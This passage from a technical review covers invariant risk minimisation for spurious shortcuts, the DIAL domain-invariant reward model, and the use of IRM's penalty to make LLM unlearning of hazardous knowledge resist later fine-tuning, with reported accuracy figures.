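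IRM worked best when the shortcut was strong and common and there was plenty of training data. With less data, some runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on the training environments. Rare shortcuts are difficult partly because the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is an average over all examples. A shortcut present in a tenth of them contributes roughly a tenth as much to the derivative as one present in all of them, and a hundredth as much to its square. The benefit of using the shortcut falls only to a tenth, so λ has to be about ten times as large to outweigh it.

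*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* says that Dranker and colleagues found limited benefits when they used text genres as environments, but Dranker and colleagues built every environment in their experiments around a known shortcut. The paper also reports that invariant language modelling, which Peyrard and colleagues introduced in 2022 to apply the same idea to training language models, helped more clearly in controlled tests of bias removal than on broad, varied collections of text.

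### When a shortcut only becomes less reliable

Inverting a shortcut produces the largest possible difference in accuracy between a model that relies on it and one that does not, but real shortcuts may only weaken. Accuracy in those cases can be estimated from the published figures, because a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on examples that fit the shortcut and on those that do not.

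In the book reviews, star ratings matched the helpfulness label in 80% of the training examples. IRM's measured lead over ERM was 17.7 points with this shortcut inverted. If the validation data had the same 80% share, the lead would be only about 3 points when ratings matched the label half the time and so carried no information, and ERM would be more accurate once they matched it in more than about 61% of cases. The same calculation for BERT and the artificial tokens gives a crossover at about 63%, and it correctly predicts the accuracies measured at a match rate of 33%.

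For actors' names, the crossover is much lower. IRM with λ = 100 is more accurate than ERM only if the inserted name matches the label in fewer than 40% of the reviews that contain one. Someone who expects a shortcut to weaken rather than reverse might therefore do better with ERM or a smaller λ.

### Reward models

A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. It can learn shortcuts such as favouring long answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applies a relative of DANN to a different problem: using a reward model on a kind of text for which nobody has collected preferences. Wu and Choudhury call their method DIAL and test it on Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters.

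DIAL replaces DANN's domain classifier with a critic that gives each text a score. The critic learns to make the average source score exceed the average target score by as much as possible, while a penalty limits how fast its scores can change. The language model learns features that shrink this difference, which estimates the Wasserstein distance, the cost of turning one distribution into the other. Unlike DANN's classifier, the critic can give a useful signal even when source and target do not overlap. A second output learns from source preferences by minimising

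−log sigmoid(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

where r is the reward. The method needs unlabelled target texts, so this is domain adaptation. The first three rows show accuracy in per cent, and the last shows the rank correlation with human scores:

| Source → target | Source preferences only | DIAL | Trained on target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
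| Tidied-up posts → original posts | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten safety examples → full dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Parts of student essays → whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL matched a model trained on target preferences in the translation test but did far worse than that model on essays. On essays, a simpler method that also trained the model to generate the preferred source answers did about as well as DIAL.

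Wu and Choudhury included one small test of a shortcut, with only 100 examples. The model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, such as a vegetable among four fruits. A model trained only on examples with four fruits can succeed by learning "not fruit", which does not help with other food groups. On new groups, the ordinary reward model often scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, while DIAL learned the intended rule.

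They acknowledge that DIAL could still fail if the source task were to find a vegetable among fruits and the target task were to find a fruit among vegetables. The model might align the features of the two tasks and keep the rule of choosing whatever is not a fruit, which gives the wrong answer in the target task. As with DANN's matching of cows with camels, the theorem behind the method does not rule this out, because it concerns the original texts and not the learned features.

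Other work on reward models tries to separate shortcuts from the features that matter. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) isolates hidden variables meant to be free of bias, then trains the reward model only on those. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to reduce reliance on length and style.

### IRM's penalty in unlearning

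Unlearning means training a language model to lose particular knowledge, such as information useful for making biological weapons. Later training on an unrelated task can bring the knowledge back. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by adding IRMv1's penalty to the unlearning objective. Each environment is a dataset that someone might later train the model on, such as school mathematics problems.

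They tested the method on Zephyr-7B-beta, a language model with seven billion parameters, and measured forgetting as the share of wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. An existing unlearning method raised this share from 36% to 68%, but the share averaged only 42% during later training on six unrelated tasks. It averaged 65% when the penalty was computed on mathematics problems alone and 64% when three datasets served as environments, so using more than one dataset gave no benefit.

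Invariance in IRM's sense can't easily explain this result, because finding an unstable feature requires comparing environments, and here there is only one. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps later training from undoing the changes made by unlearning, and their measurements of the weights support this for one unlearning method. But the penalty constrains only one multiplier, while later training can change billions of weights.

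The protection was also incomplete. After training on just 60 examples of the forgotten material, the share of wrong answers fell from 68% to 54% with the penalty and to 36% without it. A competing method designed to resist this kind of relearning kept the share at 60%. The main practical advantage of IRM's penalty was speed. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, it protected against unrelated training about as well as a method that simulates later attacks, but took two hours instead of about five days.
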